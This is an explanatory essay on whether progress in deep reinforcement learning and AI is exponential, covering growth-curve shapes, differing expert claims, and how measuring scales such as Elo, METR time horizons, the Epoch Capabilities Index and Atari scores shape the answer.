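# Is AI progress exponential? How to assess growth forecasts for deep reinforcement learning

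## The claim of exponential progress and the terms needed to examine it

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) is a method of training a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The network acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Researchers first used deep RL mainly on video games, board games and simulated robots. Since OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, o1-preview, in September 2024, AI companies have also used it to make language models better at mathematics, programming and operating computers. Many people in those companies call the progress since then exponential, and some expect it to stay so for years. Others who work on similar systems think the word is wrong. The two groups disagree partly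 about the evidence, and in good part because people use "exponential" to mean different things.

### How deep RL works

The standard small example is an Atari game. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained networks to play games for the Atari 2600, a 1980s console, from the screen image. The network is the agent, which chooses the actions, and its environment is a software copy of the console. At each step the agent receives the screen image and picks one of between 4 and 18 possible actions, depending on the game. The environment then advances the game, and the change in score is the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it has seen. Learning means finding a policy that collects more reward over the whole game, which is difficult because an action may not raise the score until thousands of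 steps later.

The network begins with random weights and no knowledge of the rules. It takes in the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and estimates, for each action, the total future reward from taking that action and playing well afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1. After a move, the training procedure compares the estimate with a better-informed one, r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward r just received plus the discounted value of the action estimated to be best on the next screen. It then adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. Over many repetitions, a late reward changes the estimates first for the screen just before the point, then for the earlier moves that set it up. To make the agent try different actions, Mnih and colleagues had it move entirely at random at the start and lowered the share of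 random moves to one in ten over the first million frames.

After training on 10 million frames per game, the method beat all earlier learning methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. It used the same design and settings for every game, but *Learning to Play* (2026), an account of reinforcement learning in games, notes that a network trained on one game could not play another well.

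Language models go through pre-training before this kind of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 then go through a reinforcement learning stage with feedback on their attempts, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. The same five terms apply. For a contest mathematics problem, the agent is the model, each action is the next piece of text, and the environment is the problem together with a checker that compares the final answer with the correct one. A simple reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Training makes the lines of reasoning that ended in correct answers more likely. Programming also suits this method because tests can check whether the code works. Companies have since extended the method to office work. *Thoughts on AI progress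 (Dec 2025)* (2025), an essay by the podcast interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments where models learn to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel.

### The shapes that growth can take

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period:

y = y₀·2^(t/T)

Here y₀ is the starting value, t the time elapsed and T the doubling time. If T is seven months, the quantity grows about 3.3-fold in a year and about 1,250-fold in six years. Taking logarithms gives log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + t/T, the equation of a straight line, so analysts look for straight lines on a logarithmic axis. Exponential growth can also be slow. A deposit earning 2% a year grows exponentially, with a doubling time of 35 years.

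Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. The review Inference compares the series 1, 11, 21 and so on with 1, 2, 4 and so on. The linear series leads for the first five steps, but after ten it stands at 101 and the doubling series at 1,024. An S-curve, y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t−t₀))), is almost indistinguishable from an exponential at first. Its growth is fastest at the inflection point t₀, where it reaches half its ceiling L, and then slows until the curve levels off. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* illustrates this with an epidemic, in which cases multiply until the infection begins to run out of people to infect. Growth can also be faster than exponential, when the doubling time keeps shrinking. In hyperbolic growth, y = A/(t* − t), each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and y approaches infinity as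 t approaches the date t*. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) discusses the possibility that AI could speed up the research that produces better AI, and adds that real conditions typically slow growth long before such a date, which turns the curve into an S.

### The claim and its opponents

Julian Schrittwieser worked on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, DeepMind's deep RL programs for Go and other games, before he joined Anthropic. On 27 September 2025 he published "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". According to PPC Land, a trade news site, he answered talk of an AI bubble with results from several evaluation frameworks that show continued exponential improvement. The "again" refers to early 2020, when, he wrote, politicians and journalists were slow to grasp the scale of the pandemic even though extrapolation had already made it obvious. The comparison is a fair warning about how badly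 people judge doubling, but nobody has an estimate of the ceiling for AI like the rough one epidemiologists had in 2020. They knew that a virus cannot infect more people than there are, and that infections were still far below that number.

In Patel's interview of 13 February 2026, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive gives a reason to expect the trend to last. Since 2017 Amodei has held that clever techniques matter little compared with a few ingredients: raw computing power, the quantity, quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, and a training objective that keeps working as everything else grows. He thinks pre-training supported this view and that RL now does too. "We're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training," he says, with performance on contest mathematics and a wide variety of other RL tasks rising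 log-linearly with the length of training.

A log-linear relationship is nearly the opposite of an exponential one, though the two are easily confused. Suppose a score S depends on compute C as S = a + b·log₂ C. Each doubling of compute then adds b points. If compute doubles every T months, the score gains b points every T months, which is linear growth. The log-linear regularity that Amodei reports for RL would therefore, on its own, turn exponential growth in compute into steady gains in score. He uses "exponential" more loosely, to describe models' progress from the level of a smart high school student to that of a college student, and then to PhD and professional work. These levels have no unit of measurement, so evenly spaced steps through them are as consistent with linear growth as with doubling.

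It is also unclear how much evidence supports the log-linear pattern. Two months earlier, Patel had complained in *Thoughts on AI progress* that RL with checkable rewards has "no well fit publicly known trend", while pre-training had a clean one across many orders of magnitude. Amodei's reply rests on what Anthropic sees internally and on charts that other companies have released. Toby Ord of Oxford used OpenAI's benchmark data in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* and found poor returns, with RL compute typically having to rise 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. Amodei's and Ord's findings can both be true, because performance can improve log-linearly with RL compute and still improve very slowly.

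Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, is among the researchers who reject the exponential picture. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, he expects progress to look "more linear than exponential when we reflect back", though he calls the changes ahead momentous. He argues that friction grows along with effort. A researcher can productively direct three or four AI agents, but few people could think up useful work for three hundred. He writes that progress feels exponential from the inside because "the bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential", and the field has gone through several sigmoids in a row, from the size of GPT-4 in 2023 to the reasoning models that followed.

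Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, turn that impression into a model. They treat the basic language model and the reasoning training as separate technologies, each following its own S-curve, and multiply their contributions. The product can look exponential as long as a new technology takes off when the last one flattens. They conclude from measurements up to November 2025 that "the data does not support exponential growth, even in shorter-term horizons". This is stronger than the rest of their paper, where they call continued exponential growth plausible and say that they mainly want to show how fragile the forecasts are. They disagree with Schrittwieser less about the shape of the past curve than about whether the next breakthrough will come in time to sustain the growth.

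### What a growth claim has to name

The claim "AI grows exponentially" is too incomplete to be true or false. Checking it requires knowing which quantity is growing, what scale it is measured on, what period the fit covers, which inputs are allowed to grow, and until what date the growth is supposed to hold.

David Rein of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, supplies two of the five when he says on AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) that the length of the tasks models can complete has grown exponentially over roughly the past five years. His quantity is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Choosing this quantity also sets the scale. Hours of work have no upper limit, whereas a percentage of correct answers cannot keep doubling because it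 stops at 100.

The choice of period can change the answer even when the data are the same. METR's original 2025 report fitted a trend to data since 2019 and found a doubling every seven months. Ge and colleagues look at September 2024 to November 2025 and see a steep straight line on a linear axis.

Inputs matter because a trend may depend on a scale-up that can happen only once. Epoch AI observed that if the compute for reasoning training kept rising tenfold every few months, as it had between o1 and o3, it would soon reach the scale of the largest training runs overall. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow too. Anyone who fits a forecast to the early phase, when reasoning training used little compute, is implicitly assuming that the phase will continue.

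The claim needs an end date, as Amodei's own example shows. He told Patel that Anthropic's revenue went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. Four more years at that rate would bring it to around $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy. He said that the curve obviously cannot go on forever and guessed that it would bend somewhat in 2026. He also does not stake the company on his own sense of timing. Fortune (2026) reported his explanation, from the same interview, that Anthropic spends less aggressively than it might because even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company.

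A claim that includes all five parts can be tested. For example, someone might claim that the length of software task the best available model completes half the time, measured in skilled-human working hours, has doubled every seven months since 2019. They might then forecast that this will continue until the end of 2028, provided that training compute keeps growing about fourfold a year.

### Inputs, scores and general capability

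A well-specified claim of exponential growth concerns one quantity, but people who call AI progress exponential usually shift between three. The first is inputs, meaning compute, money and data. The second is test scores. The third is general capability, meaning the ability to do many kinds of task, including kinds that were not part of the system's training or testing.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) report that the compute used to train leading models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024, and that the difficulty of the tasks models can complete doubles every seven months. From this they conclude that AI systems become "over three times more capable each year" and would be more than 1,000 times as capable within six years. The arithmetic is correct, but task length is the quantity that triples each year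 in their data, and no measurement shows that a system able to finish a three-hour task is three times as capable as one that can finish a one-hour task. They add the important caveat that it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

Predicting scores from inputs requires a law of returns. Under the log-linear law, exponential growth in inputs would produce linear gains in scores. *From AGI to ASI* says that exponential growth in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) could produce linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, or anything in between. It does take recent benchmark results as a sign that progress has been faster than linear.

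How much benchmark scores reveal about general capability depends on how far training carries over to other tasks, and the two camps disagree about that. In his earlier Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*, Lambert says that AI companies treat the popular benchmarks as training goals and pay for new data that looks practically identical to the test questions. If so, a score that rises sharply within a year shows that a company trained for that benchmark. Amodei answers with the history of pre-training. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow body of literary text and generalised badly, while GPT-2 was trained on a broad range of internet text and began to handle things it had never seen. He expects RL to follow the same pattern as the training tasks spread from contest mathematics to code and then to many other areas, and he says that skills are already carrying over from tasks with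 checkable answers to tasks without them. If he is right, scores should also rise on tasks that no company trained for.

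## How the measuring scale decides whether progress looks exponential

Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AI is improving exponentially, because the shape of a growth curve depends on the measuring scale as well as on the progress. Elo ratings, which compare the strength of chess and Go players, illustrate this in games where everyone agrees on what counts as success.

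### Elo ratings and winning odds

The Elo system gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If A's rating is D points above B's, A's expected score (counting a draw as half a win) is 10^(D/400) times B's. If a program gains 100 points every year and plays against its original version, the ratio of its expected score to the original's is multiplied each year by 10^(100/400), or about 1.78.

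| Year | Rating gain | Odds against the original version | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the rating grows linearly, the odds grow exponentially with a doubling time of about 1.2 years, and the expected score climbs quickly and then levels off below 100%.

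An Elo rating has no natural zero, so it makes no sense to call a player rated 2800 twice as good as one rated 1400. Odds can be compared in this way. In the Bradley–Terry model behind the Elo formula, each player has a positive strength, and the odds that A beats B are A's strength divided by B's. Toby Ord, in a comment on Jacob Hilton's note *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, pictures strength as the number of tickets each player puts into a hat before someone draws the winner. The Elo system takes the logarithm of strength, multiplies it by 400 and adds a constant to match an older chess scale. Ord therefore thinks linear progress in Elo "is really exponential progress in the raw quantity".

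The raw quantity here is the odds of winning, and even in chess that may differ from what people mean by skill. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, points out that the best chess engines would never lose to a human, however many games they played. Their odds are in effect infinite, but few people would call them infinitely better at chess. Lewis thinks they never lose less because they play superhuman moves than because losing takes a clear mistake and they don't make any.

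The returns to computing power in DeepMind's AlphaGo look different when measured in Elo ratings than in odds of winning. DeepMind rated versions of the program that ran on different amounts of hardware. Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) reports that the smallest version used 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor (GPU) and had a rating of around 2200, an amateur's level. The largest used 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, and its rating was well over 3000, a professional's level. Going from 1 GPU to 280 takes about eight doublings, so each doubling added somewhat more than 100 points on average. On the Elo scale, exponential growth in hardware produced roughly linear progress, or slightly less, which looks like steeply diminishing returns. But each doubling of GPUs also nearly doubled the program's odds of beating a given opponent, and by that measure the returns seem hardly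 to diminish at all.

A scale on which progress forms a straight line is still convenient for forecasting, whatever its units mean. Just before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, Brundage extended the line from the 2 seconds per move used in DeepMind's tests to roughly the equivalent of 5 minutes per move. Assuming that returns to hardware would stay the same, he estimated a rating of about 3500, close to Lee's.

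### Scores with a ceiling

Most AI tests report the percentage of correct answers, which cannot exceed 100%. A score of 10% that doubles every year reaches 80% after three years and cannot double again. Its growth then has to slow, even if the system keeps improving as fast as before.

Progress in image recognition is easy to misread. Accuracy in ImageNet, a competition in classifying photographs, jumped in 2012 with the arrival of deep learning and then began to level off, so by 2017 progress looked as if it was slowing. But the negative logarithm of the error rate had risen roughly linearly from 2010 to 2016, apart from the jump in 2012. If a system's error rate falls from 16% to 8%, 4% and 2% in successive years, for example, its accuracy rises from 84% to 92%, 96% and 98%. The yearly gains in accuracy shrink from 8 points to 4 and then 2, but on a logarithmic scale of errors, each year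 brings the same improvement. The number of images the system classifies per mistake doubles every year, from about 6 to 50.

Log-odds stretch both ends of the percentage scale. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about 4.6 at 99% and about −4.6 at 1%. If the score follows the S-curve p = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t−t₀))), its log-odds are k(t − t₀), a straight line with no ceiling. Steady progress in log-odds would therefore produce a benchmark score that flattens near 100%.

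Some slowdowns still show on a logarithmic scale, where each halving of the error rate counts as equal progress. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the lowest error rate fell from 0.7–0.8% in 1998 to about 0.4% within five years, then took more than a decade to halve again.

The choice among these scales depends on what the system is for, so it can't be made by mathematics alone. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, where almost all the value may lie in removing the last fraction of a percent of errors, with a system that makes scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero could be transformative and raising it further would matter less. Going from 98% to 99% could therefore be much more important for the autopilot.

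### How METR converts success rates into hours

METR avoids the ceiling by reporting the length of the tasks a model can complete instead of the share it completes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), by two statisticians at Berkeley, describes the procedure. METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, such as implementing a function or training a classifier. METR pays several software engineers, typically about four, to attempt each task and times them. The geometric mean of the successful attempts' times becomes the task's human time. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not obtain valid timings and uses an expert's value instead. Each AI then attempts the same tasks on its own, usually several times, and an automatic scorer records success or failure, regardless of how long the AI takes.

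The next step is to fit a curve for each AI that relates its probability of success p to the human time t:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t

Here α reflects how able the AI is, and β how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length t at which the log-odds are zero, or 2^(α/β). For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Hilton reran METR's code and obtained α = 4.13 and β = 0.70, which gives a time horizon of 2^5.9 minutes, almost exactly an hour. The same curve predicts success about 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks and 20% of the time on 4-hour tasks.

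The formula also shows how the horizon can grow exponentially while the AI's performance improves linearly, because the horizon doubles each time α rises by β. Lewis compared METR's horizons with the plain percentage of tasks that each model completed and found that a gain of about six percentage points corresponded to one doubling. Progress on the suite is a fairly straight line that steepens around 2024 when plotted as a percentage, but it curves upwards when the same results are plotted in hours.

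METR's formula does not by itself produce the exponential. Release dates play no part in the fit, so nothing in the procedure forces newer models onto a steady doubling. METR also measured the human times independently of the AIs, and task length could have turned out to have little to do with how hard a task is for AIs. Lewis accepts this but suggests that the exponential may come from people. The time a person needs seems to explode as a task gets harder for them. A child might need weeks with a textbook to solve a problem that takes a doctoral student in mathematics an hour, though few would say that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. The length of a task therefore depends on who does it. On tasks from the maintenance of its own code, METR found that its engineers were about ten times faster than the people it had hired.

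### The horizon as the exponential of an Elo rating

Hilton's note gives a precise form to the resemblance between horizons and game ratings. It treats an attempt at a task as a contest between the AI and the task. A longer task has more steps and so a better chance of containing a very hard one. Let the task draw n_T random numbers, standing for the difficulty of its steps, and let the AI draw n_M numbers from the same distribution. The AI succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. Since each of the n_M + n_T numbers is equally likely to be the highest overall, the probability of success is

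n_M/(n_M + n_T)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with n_M and n_T as the strengths. If n_T is proportional to the task's human time, then n_M is proportional to the AI's time horizon, because n_M equals n_T on tasks where the AI has a 50% chance of success. The horizon can therefore be used as the AI's strength, and its logarithm is an Elo rating. Each doubling of the horizon doubles the odds of success on every task and raises the rating by 120 points. So the same progress can be described as a horizon that doubles at regular intervals or a rating that rises by 120 points in each interval.

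The model predicts that every AI's success curve should have a slope of about 1 when human time is measured on a natural-log scale. Hilton could check this against METR's data, where the slopes of 14 AIs, from GPT-2 to o1, ranged from 0.71 to 1.13. Most were slightly below 1, which is expected if human time is a noisy measure of n_T, because noise flattens the curve.

Hilton proposed this as an alternative to a model from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, which assumes that an AI is equally likely to fail in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. The chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by h, so p = 2^(−t/h), and h is both the AI's half-life and its 50% horizon. The two models differ most on long tasks. On a task four times as long as the horizon, Ord's predicts 6% success and Hilton's 20%. Hilton notes that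 Ord's model leaves out an AI's ability to recover from small errors, and that Hilton's leaves out failures on steps other than the hardest. Ord called his model a null hypothesis that he expected others to beat. He later reported in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate is probably not constant, and the decline he describes fits Hilton's formula better.

The choice between Ord's model and Hilton's matters less than it may seem for the question of exponential growth, because in both models an exponential in hours corresponds to a straight line on a scale that people would ordinarily accept as a measure of skill. In Ord's model, a doubling of the horizon means that the AI fails half as often per minute of work, which is the same halving of errors as in the ImageNet example. In Hilton's, a doubling means a fixed gain in rating.

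### A straight line from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws such a line from much broader data. Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score per model. It assumes that model m's score on benchmark b follows

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ is the logistic S-curve, C_m the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, Epoch can estimate all these values together. A model earns a higher index by doing well on benchmarks that other models find hard, and the index has no maximum.

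Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among models without reasoning training. An earlier estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* put the frontier's rate at about 15 points a year from April 2024. Time horizons doubled several times over the same period. These trends are consistent because, when Epoch launched the index, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year is nearly three doublings, or about a sevenfold increase in the horizon. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* takes the logarithm of the horizons before comparing them with the index, which makes both roughly linear. Lewis calls the two graphs essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis.

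The linear rise of the ECI is therefore poor evidence that AI progress is "really" linear. Like Elo, the index is an interval scale, with equal steps but an arbitrary zero. Epoch first scored GPT-5 at 2.7, then rescaled the index so that the model scores 150. Any doubling time calculated from the index would depend on where the zero is set, so the index can't show exponential growth.

Epoch says that a 10-point gain on the ECI should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis replies that this equal spacing comes from Epoch's assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve, with only its position and steepness free to vary. Without that assumption, the data show which models are better but not by how much. The assumption may have little practical effect on the overall trend, but it could matter more for the 2024 acceleration, which appears in both the ECI and METR's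 horizons. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around the same time, and they suited reasoning models and separated them more sharply than older tests had. METR's suite has a similar transition from very short tasks to longer ones, and scores begin to rise faster near that point. These changes in the tests might explain the acceleration, though Lewis describes this explanation as far from conclusive. If it is right, the two measures share a flaw and do not independently confirm each other.

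### Why a tenfold gain can mean different things

On METR's logarithmic plot, going from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much space as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian asked whether both steps add the same amount of difficulty for AIs. METR's formula assumes they do, because it makes difficulty a straight-line function of the logarithm of the time humans take on a task. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve that only has to keep rising, and fitted it to the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. They used item-response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests, which estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together.

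The curve is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. Tasks in that band are about equally hard for an AI, even though they take people different amounts of time. A slight improvement can therefore move a model's 50% crossing from one end of the band to the other, so a rise from 4 to 15 minutes may mean very little. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that the jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

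To check whether the extra flexibility was just fitting noise, they divided the tasks into five groups by family and predicted each group's results from a fit to the other four. Their two new models did better than the straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures. The improvement came largely from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For most individual AIs the difference could not be distinguished from zero, and for the strongest AIs the old and new curves are nearly the same. The result casts doubt on how much progress the doublings around 2023 and 2024 represented, but much less doubt on the later multi-hour horizons.

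Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each AI's estimated ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the pair's own corrected horizons did. METR's method may thus have been measuring an Elo-like ability and labelling it in minutes. If so, the straight line on METR's plot is good evidence of steady gains in ability, but weaker evidence that each doubling of hours represents the same achievement. The past relation between time and difficulty also may not hold for tasks longer than those in the suite, which go up to about 30 hours. Week-long tasks might be barely harder for AIs than day-long ones, or far harder.

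### "5000 times more capable"

O'Neill and colleagues forecast that AI in 2030 will be "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4" and 200 times more capable than GPT-5. They measure capability by the length of task that a model completes with 80% probability, so their threefold yearly gain in capability is a gain in task length. They project this length from data for 2019–2025, assuming that it keeps doubling every seven months. The GPT-4 comparison is consistent with that rate, because a 5000-fold increase takes about 12.3 doublings, or about 86 months, and 86 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023 falls in the first half of 2030.

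The number would be very different on another scale. By Epoch's rough exchange rate, 12.3 doublings are about 61 ECI points, which would take the index from GPT-4's 126 to about 187. In Hilton's model, the same doublings are about 1,480 Elo points. On a task that GPT-4 completes half the time, the odds of success would rise to 5,000 to 1, a 99.98% chance. Successes would double, and failures would become 2,500 times rarer.

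O'Neill and colleagues' paper also cites a framework that scores AI across ten areas of cognition, on which GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 57%. By that measure, GPT-5 is about twice as capable as GPT-4, whereas the two forecasts for 2030 imply that it is 25 times as capable (5000 divided by 200). The framework stops at 100%, so no system could score four times as high as GPT-4. Neither ratio measures how many times more capable GPT-5 is.

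Treating time horizons as a direct measure of capability also leads to odd conclusions about existing models. Lewis cites 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If minutes were units of capability, this one update would be a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. On the ECI, the same update is a gain of 5 points, compared with about 24 points from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Lewis admits that the example is somewhat unfair, because the uncertainty is very large at the top of METR's range and the update was above trend. But an update that was on trend would raise the same problem once the horizon had doubled, because each doubling of a quantity adds more than all its earlier growth combined.

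The forecast becomes reasonable when we specify the quantity being measured. If the trend continues, by 2030 AI will complete, with 80% probability, software tasks about 5000 times as long as those GPT-4 could complete. This prediction is remarkable, and it is specific enough to be proven wrong.

### Units with a meaning outside the test

Saying that a measure has doubled is informative when its unit means something outside the test. Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* includes time horizons, the profits an AI agent earns, and the time people save by working with AI among the measures with natural units. Elo ratings and the number of turns a model takes to learn a game also have clear units, but these are specific to a particular activity. Most popular benchmarks have neither kind of unit. A FrontierMath score, for instance, is the share of a few hundred difficult mathematics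 problems that a model solves. If a new model solves 60 more of them, its mathematical ability may have improved a great deal, or it may have picked up one skill that all 60 required. Vaintrob would use such scores to rank models roughly and to note milestones, but not to extend trend lines.

Human hours are a natural unit, but how well they measure usefulness outside the test is uncertain. An AI that can complete an isolated eight-hour task cannot necessarily do a day's work. Lewis notes that while horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software engineers found that using AI made them anywhere from about 20% slower to about 20% faster, with many caveats about the speedup. Lewis prefers money as the least bad measure. The amount customers will pay for a better model does not show how much more capable it is, but a doubling of that amount has a definite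 meaning. The same is true of the cost of completing a fixed task.

Another natural unit for measuring progress in deep RL is the amount of experience an algorithm needs, counted in game frames or simulation steps. If one algorithm needs 100 million frames to reach a certain score and another needs 50 million, the second is twice as sample-efficient, regardless of how much a point in the game is worth.

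## Growth measured on video games and simulated robots

Atari games provide the longest measured record of progress in deep RL, because researchers have tested new algorithms on the same few dozen games for more than a decade. From 2015 to 2020, scores, training experience and sample efficiency all grew roughly exponentially, at different rates. Much of the growth in scores came from training on far more experience in each game.

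### Scores relative to a human player

Points in one game are not comparable with points in another. A professional games tester scores about 30 in Breakout and about 70,000 in Private Eye. Researchers therefore convert the points in each game into a human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Normalised scores set random play at 0% and the human tester at 100%. For Breakout, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for the tester. The algorithm presented in *NASDAQ* (2026) reached 17 points after about two hours of play, a normalised score of (17 − 1.7)/(30.5 − 1.7), or 53%. In Boxing, random play earns 0.1 points and the tester 12.1. The algorithm scored 75, or 624% when normalised. The mean of the two normalised scores is 339%, although the agent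 is well below human level in Breakout.

Because a single game can inflate the mean like this, the usual headline figure became the median over 57 games. Researchers train a separate copy of one algorithm on each game, with the same settings, and rank the 57 normalised scores. The median is the 29th. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out a weakness in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*: the median would not change if the scores on nearly half the games were zero. A median of 200% also doesn't mean twice the skill of a human, since doubling the points may be easy in one game and very hard in another. Some games also have a low maximum score. Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so even a perfect win scores only 118%.

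### The forecasts for 2016 and 2017

In April 2016, Brundage plotted the best median scores so far and extended them with a linear and an exponential curve. In May he predicted that the best median would be roughly 190–250% by the end of the year. Two DeepMind papers later that year reported medians in that range, one near the bottom and one near the top.

In January 2017 he extended the lines by another year. The best median score was then about 150%, or about 250% for a system with settings tuned separately for each game. He gave an 80% chance that the best median would be between 300% and 500% at the end of 2017, a range that covered linear growth and a moderate exponential. He gave a 60% chance to the upper part, 400–500%, which he associated with exponential growth. He also warned that scores might level off sooner, because each test game lasts a fixed time and so has a maximum score.

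*Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) reports that both forecasts came true. A system called Ape-X reached a median of 434%. But Ape-X used hundreds of processors to play many copies of each game at once, and it trained on 22.8 billion frames per game instead of the usual 200 million. The best result with resources comparable to those of 2016 was 223%, well below the bottom of Brundage's range. It came from Rainbow, which combined several recent improvements to the method of Mnih and colleagues.

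Brundage had asked Marc Bellemare, one of the creators of the Atari test, to help judge the forecasts. Bellemare accepted Ape-X as the best result available, but thought comparing it with earlier systems was "more measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers" than progress in the technology. He said the forecasts had failed if the comparison held compute fixed. But he also saw a case for counting Ape-X, since making a learning method work across hundreds of machines is an achievement too.

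On the first reading, a rise from 150% to 434% in a year means doubling in about 8 months, while on the second, a rise to only 223% means doubling in about 21 months. Brundage's trend line was sensible, but he had not said which inputs were allowed to grow.

Other forecasts were hard to score because of measurement problems. Brundage gave a 70% chance that some agent would match the score of A3C, a 2016 algorithm, with 5% of its data. He and Bellemare agreed that Rainbow had done so, but only after reading values off graphs and trying to estimate how much data A3C had used. Their estimates ranged from 320 million frames to about a billion. Brundage also gave a 70% chance to a clearly superhuman score on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards are rare and hard to find. No algorithm achieved this reliably. One training run had done so in 2016, but runs that differed only in their random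 numbers or settings had not. Overall, he found that his extrapolations of measured trends did better than forecasts based on expert opinion or on how fashionable a research area was.

### Frames, scores and sample efficiency from 2015 to 2020

In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Dorner (2021) gave a more systematic answer to how much progress came from extra experience. Dorner fixed a level of performance and counted the samples S (game frames or simulation steps) that each algorithm needed to reach it. Sample efficiency is then 1/S.

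Dorner read the sample counts off the training curves in published papers rather than rerunning the algorithms. For the date of each paper, he recorded the best efficiency achieved so far, and he fitted an exponential to those values. Papers that didn't improve on the best result still count, so a long period without improvement lengthens the estimated doubling time. Besides Atari, he covered simulated robots that learn to move, either from exact data about their state or from images alone.

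| Quantity | Estimated doubling time |
|---|---|
| Frames per game in the most ambitious Atari projects | about 7 months |
| Best median Atari score, any number of frames | 12 months |
| Best median Atari score, 200 million frames | 23 months |
| Sample efficiency on Atari | 10–18 months |
| Sample efficiency on simulated robots, from state data | 5–24 months |
| Sample efficiency on simulated robots, from images | 4–9 months |

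The number of frames grew fastest, rising 450-fold from 200 million per game in 2015 to 90 billion. That is an increase from about 39 days of continuous play to nearly 48 years. Projects could process this many frames because they ran many simulations in parallel on faster hardware. DQN, the 2015 version of Mnih and colleagues' method, took 9.5 days to train on 200 million frames, while DeepMind's MuZero processed 20 billion in 12 hours in 2019.

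The best median score doubled about twice as fast when researchers could use any number of frames as when they kept to 200 million. Dorner interprets this to mean that roughly half of the progress came from using more samples and the other half from better algorithms and more computation per sample. He cautions that the slopes are uncertain because each line is fitted to few data points. Still, his estimated doubling time of 23 months for a fixed number of frames is close to the 21 months implied by Rainbow's score in 2017.

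The sample-efficiency estimates depend on the level of performance chosen. On Atari, the number of frames needed to match DQN halved every 11 months, while the number needed for C51, a stronger algorithm from 2017, halved every 18 months. The fastest trends cannot last. On one task, where a simulated figure learns to walk from images, efficiency doubled every 5 months. If that continued, the figure would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years, which Dorner considers almost certainly impossible.

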